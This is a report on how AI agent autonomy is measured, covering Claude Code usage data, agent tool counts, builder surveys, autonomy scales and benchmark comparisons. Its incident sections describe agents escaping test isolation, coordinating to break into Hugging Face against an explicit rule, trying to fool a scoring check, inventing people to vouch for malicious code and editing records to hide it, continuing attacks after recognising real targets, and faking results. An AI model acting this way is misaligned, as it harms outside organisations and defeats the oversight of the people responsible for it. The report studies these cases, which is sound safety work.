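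Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same throughout.

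Claude Code needs the user's approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

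That is plausible, but the heaviest users are unusual. The approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start. People who let it run and regretted it may also have stopped using it, which would raise the average among those who remained.

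The agent's own behaviour also affects how long it works alone. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well.

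On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes wrongly judged that one was. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. They could still be too low, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

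The 0.8% is a share of actions, and the share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If each action in a 100-action job had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of such jobs would include at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). The real figure is probably lower, since irreversible actions are likely concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers.

People were also less involved in the hardest work. They appeared to take part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

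### Whether the models could have handled more

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of its argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. But a long turn shows only that a user let the agent continue, and the work may have been poor. In 17% of interruptions, the user stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

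Results from Anthropic's own staff are more informative because they include success rates. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic also released Opus 4.5 in November, so staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. If so, they gave it more freedom as it became more capable, and the drop is not evidence that they had been holding back a model that could already do more.

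Anthropic also compares its longest turns, which by then lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a human would need to do the work. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would do 4.9 hours of human work in 42 minutes, so speed alone could account for the gap.

The five-hour horizon is also for 50% success. At 80%, the horizon was only 27 minutes, and the same fast agent would finish a task of that length in about four minutes. A user who wanted that reliability would have little reason to leave it running for 42 minutes. The typical 45-second turn is much shorter than four minutes, but this may only be because most requests are small.

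Some overhang probably exists for routine coding, where people can test the result and undo mistakes, but these figures don't measure its size. Researchers could randomly assign coding sessions to automatic or step-by-step approval and compare the finished work, including the effort needed to repair mistakes. If the results were equally good, the step-by-step approvals would have been unnecessary.

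### The tools that agents can use

An agent can act only through its tools, so a record of those tools shows what it could affect. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examined 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package the tools in small programs called MCP servers.

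Stein divides the tools into three classes. Perception tools read information, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse it. Action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools, and human reviewers agreed with it on 81% of those they checked.

Only 36% of the published tools are action tools, but their share of use, estimated from downloads, rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software development and other computing work accounted for 67% of all tools and 90% of server downloads.

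Stein calculates the 65% from downloads of whole servers, counting each download as one use of every tool in the server. A browser server with 20 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading would add 20 uses of action tools each time somebody downloaded it, even if the agent only read web pages. The 65% is therefore not the share of agents' actions that changed something.

The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of tools of all kinds rose 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown roughly in step with the rest. Many payment tools handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. Outside finance, tools for high-stakes professions usually help with less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

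Published tools are an indirect measure of use. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers have download figures, companies' private tools don't appear, and a developer may install a tool and never use it. Stein suggests that the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. The larger problem is that granted autonomy depends, as he says, on how an agent is configured and not on which tools it has. Two companies could install the same payment tool, but one might let its agent spend freely while the other requires a manager to approve every transfer.

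### What builders and product documents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had a system in production or on trial with real users. Of the 60 who gave a number of steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

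The 68% is based on 60 answers, so it has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The respondents also came from AI events, an online course and the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical of builders. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used workflows with a fixed structure, which helps explain the limits. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. It does each step on its own but can't change the plan. Another agent investigates faults in live software, but it can only read the system and write a report for an engineer.

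Teams restricted their agents mainly because they couldn't rely on them, and errors became more common as tasks grew more complex. Mistakes could also go unnoticed for a long time. If an agent handling insurance work made a mistake, it might be discovered only when the company lost money or a patient had to wait longer for approval.

These answers are evidence against a large overhang outside coding in 2025. Of the builders surveyed, 80% wanted higher productivity, which gave them a reason to automate more, yet they limited their agents' autonomy. Even a perfect agent would face some limits, because companies also have to satisfy security and compliance rules. But unreliability was the main problem, which supports the claim that systems of that time were less capable than experts of working alone. The teams that named their models used ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so the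 answers are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses product documents to describe 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It uses the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues had proposed earlier, from level 1, where the user does the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants were usually at levels 1 to 3, browser agents at levels 4 and 5, and business agents at levels 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them.

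An agent's level of autonomy can depend heavily on its settings. HubSpot's agents for business users ask for approval by default, but a company can set them to start whenever its data changes and act without approval. For platforms like this, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent that a customer could easily set up. The index therefore measures how much autonomy a product allows, whereas Pan and colleagues asked how much builders had chosen to give. The index also can't show how common closely supervised agents are, because it included only products that reached at least level 2.

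Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and didn't test the agents. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four could run autonomously but had none. Of 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank. A blank may mean that the developer has no safeguard, or only that it hasn't published anything about one.

### Research led by AI at Anthropic

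Anthropic has also reported how much of its own AI research Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company rates its work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

By the company's own count, 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. So most of it was still done under close human direction. None had reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as an AI identifying a problem, solving it and putting the solution into use without anyone's involvement.

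The figures also show that a person can supervise agents without watching most of what they do. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 700 a day. That low share is reassuring only if the monitor catches most of the bad decisions. A second automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people receive about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Staff presumably also look at the results of the work they assign.

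The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If people still have to approve the code, Claude can write more of it without gaining more permission to act alone. But the pressure to review less carefully will grow as the amount of code increases.

All of these percentages are self-reported. Mint says that Anthropic rated its work from internal records, including Slack messages. The result depends on how the company divides research into tasks and decides who led each one. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, and concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.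 Work records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on people's impressions.

External evaluators may soon be able to check the new figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to that of its own employees. They could then rate a sample of the work and see whether they also get about 26%.

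### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess an agent without running it. A rater reads its scaffold code and scores the agent's impact, which depends on what it can do and where, and its oversight, which depends on how people direct and monitor it. Across these two categories, the rater gives five attributes a lower, middle or higher score for autonomy.

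| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the computer it runs on |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end to the interactions |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

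Three researchers used this scheme on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight could run any code, seven never consulted the user, and all ten kept some record of what they did.

The method requires few resources and avoids the danger of running an unfamiliar agent. It works best for explicit settings, such as the one in AutoGen that makes an agent ask for human input always, never, or only to decide when to stop. Even explicit settings can be misleading. An agent that "always" asks may go ahead after a delay if its developer has added an automatic reply, and an agent that consults the user may pass work to other agents that don't.

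The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on actions, meaning what an agent can do, was only 0.30. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers often add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes the code harder to interpret.

Feng and colleagues object that reading the code also misses how people use the agent. For example, it can't show whether users read what they approve. It doesn't measure capability either. If a developer replaced a strong model with a weak one without changing the scaffold, the agent would get the same score but complete far less of its work.

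### How each measure would treat the same agent

Suppose a manufacturer builds an agent that uses Claude through the API to pay suppliers. When an invoice arrives, the agent checks it against the order and pays it in four steps, using a payment tool the company wrote. Nobody approves the payments, but an accountant reviews them every Friday.

| Measure | What it would probably record | What it would miss |
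|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API sample | A few separate tool calls with no person involved | The accountant's review |
| Stein's count of tools | Nothing, because the payment tool is private | The whole agent |
| Pan and colleagues' survey | The fixed workflow and the company's reasons for it, if somebody responds | Anything the builder leaves out or gets wrong |
| AI Agent Index | Nothing, because the agent isn't a public product | The whole agent |
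| Code inspection | A payment tool and no request for approval | The accountant's review and how well the agent works |

The agent would look entirely unsupervised in both Anthropic's sample and the code inspection. The survey could reveal Friday's review, but only if the builder thought to mention it. Whether that review is adequate supervision depends on how large the payments are and whether a supplier would return money sent by mistake.

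None of these methods measures how many wrong payments the accountant finds, though that is the most useful number for the manufacturer. If she found none in six months, she could reasonably start checking only a sample, but if she found several a week, the agent should have to ask before it pays.

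## Incidents in which agents acted with little or no human direction

Usage records mostly describe ordinary work, in which people set small tasks and check the results. Case reports cover unusual events, such as an attack or a test that went wrong, and reconstruct what the agents did and who told them to. The most detailed reports all involve hacking. In 2025, people chose an agent's targets and approved its main steps. In the summer of 2026, agents under test attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

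### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

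People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then worked alone until it needed approval. A person decided whether it should move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, whether it could use stolen passwords to get further, and which data to take. The attackers were therefore roughly approvers, level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

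Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical", or hands-on, work in the attack. This estimate excludes choosing the targets and presumably building the software that ran Claude. The figure also depends on the unit of measurement. Anthropic puts the people's share at 10% to 20% of total effort, but in the example above they accounted for between 1% and 14% of the working time.

The main reason to doubt these shares is that Anthropic inferred them from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, Claude received several requests per second, which is good evidence that nobody was typing each one. The request rate is much weaker evidence of how little the attackers did, because Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude. If an attacker spent a day checking passwords with other tools, that work would not appear in Anthropic's records. The report names no victims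 and includes no logs, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because the report recommends using AI for cyber defence, which Anthropic sells.

The report is more convincing about Claude's errors, since a company has little reason to invent them. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. We can't tell whether a handful of break-ins from 30 attempts is a good result, because no human team tried the same targets.

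### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Some agents found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied four private collections of code.

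Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a message board that agents had set up without permission, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

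No person directed the attack. OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness, but agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

The agents did direct one another, however. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many agents therefore joined because another agent had asked them to, perhaps treating its message much like a user's instruction. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this.

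Impossible tasks were a major cause of the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and an agent that keeps trying to complete an impossible task can only do so by illegitimate means.

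The two reports give different explanations for why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the attack was one step in a longer plan that the agents devised themselves.

### Tests by AISI and Anthropic

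In the same month, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. They occurred in ten of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

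AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, turned off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the exercise to solve it. These prompts can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

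Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. According to the prompts, everything was simulated and Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

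The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs but continued. Mythos 5 suspected it but dismissed the idea, partly because it took the computers' date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

These are weaker examples of unsanctioned initiative than the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had told Claude to break into a system and set no limits on where to look, whereas OpenAI's agents knowingly broke an explicit rule.

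### Persistence without reliable results

The Hugging Face agents worked for days, divided up the labour and got past several obstacles, but much of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the secret answer that would prove success on any task. They held it back because they believed a second check would disqualify an answer obtained by cheating, and spent the next few days trying to defeat that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answer and passed.

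Mythos 5 showed plenty of initiative in AISI's exercise but made a similar mistake. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), it targeted two software developers who had no connection to the exercise because of coincidental matches in its searches.

The agents' failure to complete their assigned ExploitGym tasks is not good evidence of low capability, since many of those tasks were impossible. The break-in itself took considerable skill, but a success by 700 agents is weak evidence of what any one of them can do. If each had only a 1% chance of finding a way in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. The real agents shared their discoveries, so their chances weren't independent, but an employer who wants one agent to do one job properly still can't infer much from the group's success.

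Hacking also suits persistent agents unusually well. A stolen password either works or doesn't, so the agent gets clear feedback, and a failed attempt usually does it little harm. An agent keeping a company's accounts, by contrast, would do a lot of damage if it made hundreds of wrong guesses before getting one right.

The investigators' own use of agents is more informative about how agents perform assigned work. They had too many records to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they also say they could not have done the investigation in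 six days without the agents.

### What a case can prove

The well-documented espionage campaign shows that a 2025 system could carry out long stretches of skilled technical work with a few minutes of human attention. It disproves the claim that 2025 systems lacked autonomy if that means none could do this, but supports the claim if it means they usually needed someone to catch their mistakes. The incidents of 2026 involved later models, so they don't establish what the 2025 systems could do.

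AISI and Anthropic both report how many runs had no incident, which is needed to calculate a rate. The rate was 8% of runs for AISI and about one run in 23,500 for Anthropic, but they counted different things. AISI counted any action outside the exercise, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic also used many different tests, most of which have no internet connection.

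The rate of unsanctioned actions is uncertain even for a single model in a single exercise. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such actions. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36%. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use, where developers' safeguards are switched on. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold with the software and instructions its customers get. OpenAI hasn't shown that customers would see the same reduction on their own tasks. Counts of incidents in ordinary use don't provide a rate either. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* (2026)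 repeats a finding that reports of misbehaviour rose five-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, but some of that rise may reflect more people using agents.

Simulated targets are a better way to measure frequency, since testers can repeat the same situation many times without endangering anyone. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, in safety documentation that includes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra still went beyond its scope in independent tests. Both findings could be true, since Astra may overstep less often than Sol but still do so sometimes.

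### Who investigates

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the organisations responsible for them. Anthropic and OpenAI reported on their own models, and AISI on its own test. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues access, but it set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they point out. They did not check OpenAI's account.

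The records may be incomplete or wrong. Agents had faked results in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but subtle ones would have been harder to spot.

Organisations also miss incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late June, for example, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and decided that they didn't need to stop it. Hugging Face found the July break-in independently. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events and disclosed the attack before anyone knew which model was behind it. By contrast, the two organisations that Anthropic reached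 about its own incidents hadn't noticed that Claude had been in their systems. Both cases were reported only because Anthropic reviewed its old test runs.

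## Can knowledge and autonomy be compared?

The claim that a system is more knowledgeable than experts but less autonomous combines two comparisons with people, which use different tests and different human standards. Part of the contrast may come from the difference in standards. The results of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, help show how much.

### One model on three tests

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Human level | Where the human level comes from |
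|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 92% | 70% | Experts who answered the questions |
| GDPval | 71% (50% wins, 21% ties) | 60.5% | What an equally good professional would score with as many ties |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 100% | The freelancer's finished product, which sets the standard |

GPT-5.2 scored 22 points above the human level on GPQA's science questions (OpenAI, *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks*, 2025), about ten points above it on GDPval's office tasks (Brand and Burnham), and 97.5 points below it on freelance projects (Center for AI Safety).

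The scaffolds also differed between tests, so a weak one could have lowered the third score without affecting the first.

The human level also changes meaning from row to row. Experts got almost a third of the GPQA questions wrong, and specialists got 38% of the AI Security Institute's private biology questions right. But freelancers can't fail the Remote Labor Index, because the organisers collected only finished work, made it the standard, and didn't ask other freelancers to attempt the same briefs. Margondai and colleagues, whose chart has a similar 100% level for TheAgentCompany, warn readers not to compare scores between the chart's rows.

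### Swapping the yardsticks

GPT-5.2's results on GPQA and GDPval look better than an expert's, but they would look worse if both benchmarks set their human standard as the Remote Labor Index does. On GPQA, the standard would be the question writer's official answer, which is correct by definition. GPT-5.2 would be eight points below that standard, and the experts who took the test would be 30 points below it. On GDPval, the model would be 29 points short, because the professional's product won 29% of the comparisons.

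The opposite swap requires guessing how often people would pass on the Remote Labor Index. To measure this, a second freelancer from the relevant trade would work from the written brief, and evaluators would compare her product with the accepted one. Freelancers would surely pass less than 100% of the time, but even a 38% pass rate, as low as the biologists' score, would be 15 times GPT-5.2's. To match GPT-5.2's rate, working freelancers would have to fail 39 out of 40 projects in their own trade, which is hard to believe.

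Comparing AI systems with one freelancer, instead of a different specialist for each project, could nearly close the gap. The index covers work from animation to architecture, and each project's standard comes from someone who does that kind of work. If one freelancer attempted all 240 projects and could complete only ten, all in her own trade, she would score 4.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%, or six projects.

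| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | People | Model's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, against experts who took the test | 92% | 70% | Ahead |
| GPQA, against the official answers | 92% | 100% | Behind |
| Freelance projects, against the accepted product | 2.5% | 100% | Far behind |
| Freelance projects, against a second specialist | 2.5% | 38% (assumed) | Far behind |
| Freelance projects, against one person attempting every trade | 2.5% | 4.2% (assumed) | Slightly behind |

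The last row doesn't help a client who needs an animation, because that client should compare the model with an animator. For that client, the model falls short however the animator's own failures are counted. The model's lead in knowledge depends more on the choice of comparison, because it comes from comparing the model with individual people who make mistakes. That comparison is reasonable, but more lenient than the one in the freelance test.

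As systems improve, the size of the deficit will depend more on which human score they are compared with. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the freelance projects in 2026. That is less than a sixth of a perfect human score, but about two fifths of the score of a specialist who passes 38%.

### Ranking systems by human percentile

Researchers have tried to put such different results on one scale. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a table for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that is at least as capable as people at most tasks. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and the rows above the lowest levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system reaches at least their 50th percentile, an Expert system at least the 90th and an Exceptional system at least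 the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

Percentiles avoid the problem of comparing systems with fallible humans on one test and infallible humans on another, because a percentile always ranks a system against a range of real people. But percentiles can't be calculated from an average alone. GPT-5.2 scored above the average for GPQA's experts, which doesn't show whether it beat 60% of them or 99%. The Remote Labor Index has no range of human scores to use.

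SecureBio's virology test does provide percentiles. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists, which would make it an Expert at this narrow task. GPT-5.5 later beat all of them, so it would count as Superhuman, although it got only 52% of the questions right. A percentile ranks a system against people but doesn't show whether the system, or even the best person, is good enough to work unchecked.

General systems are harder to rate. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI, the lowest AI level, even though the chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple coding. According to Lassiter and Bent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels based on the range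 of tasks a system has mastered.

Autonomy has a separate table with six levels, from a person doing everything to a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't determine which one people should choose. These levels describe a working arrangement, so they mostly measure how much autonomy people grant a system. The ability to work alone has no row or column of its own. It would appear only in the first table, as good performance on long tasks and on what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

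They predicted that full autonomy would probably succeed only with an Exceptional AGI or better. Developers did not wait for that level of ability before building highly autonomous systems. By the end of 2025, browser agents were already at the top two levels of the similar scale that Staufer and colleagues used, which suggests that the autonomy people permit can exceed a system's ability as well as fall short of it.

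### Adding up human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They list ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth up to ten points, for a maximum of 100.

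| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores roughly match the common view of systems of its time. It got nearly full marks for knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, and none for storing new long-term memories. Thirteen of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from mathematics and reasoning. Its score for retrieving memories, which includes not making things up, was the same as GPT-4's.

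The profile can't show that a model knows more than experts, because its general knowledge questions cover only what most well-educated people have come across, such as the main goals of the Congress of Vienna. Knowledge beyond that earns no points, so a model that had memorised every virology journal could still score at most ten points on these questions.

Autonomy isn't one of the ten abilities either. Planning appears as one of five parts of reasoning, and an agent also needs memory to work on a long job. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure neither specialised economic know-how nor the likelihood of automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, criticises their definition for not stating whether prompted performance is enough. This matters for unsupervised work because a model may write a good plan when asked but not notice,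 halfway through a job, that it needs a new one.

The total also depends on the decision to add the scores. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it would remember nothing from the day before. If the ten scores were multiplied instead, GPT-5 would get zero. Neither rule is right for all work. Strong knowledge can make up for weak memory when a task needs a single answer, but much less so when an agent has to remember what a client said last week.

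### One index for models, and what happens when people join it

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number based on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take. The formula is

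expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. A computer estimates all three quantities together from the scores.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the current scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model at 130 should score about 23% and 4%.

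The index predicts autonomous capability quite well. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85, where 1 means a perfect fit. Even GPQA scores alone gave 0.75. Models that knew more science also tended to complete longer software tasks, so the two abilities have improved together. But this correlation doesn't show whether the models' knowledge or their autonomy is closer to that of human experts.

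Epoch AI calculates the index from models' scores only, so it has no human level. Even if one were added, the index could not represent a system that is more knowledgeable than experts but less autonomous, whatever the scores were. All the slopes are positive, so the formula predicts that a model with higher capability than an expert will do better on every benchmark.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully represent a model. For example, Claude models did better on software repairs than the index predicted, and worse on a test with images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those models.

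The limits of a single index are much more obvious when it covers people as well as models. Almost everybody does well on some puzzle tests, while people without specialist training do little better than guessing on GPQA. Many models show the reverse pattern. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore estimates four separate abilities for models and people: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question tests. The four estimates predict scores left out of the calculation much better than a single index does.

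This is the closest anyone has come to placing knowledge, autonomy and people on comparable scales, and its results fit the claim. By late August 2026, the best models were above every group of people on scientific knowledge but only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities, so they must have been below that level at the end of 2025.

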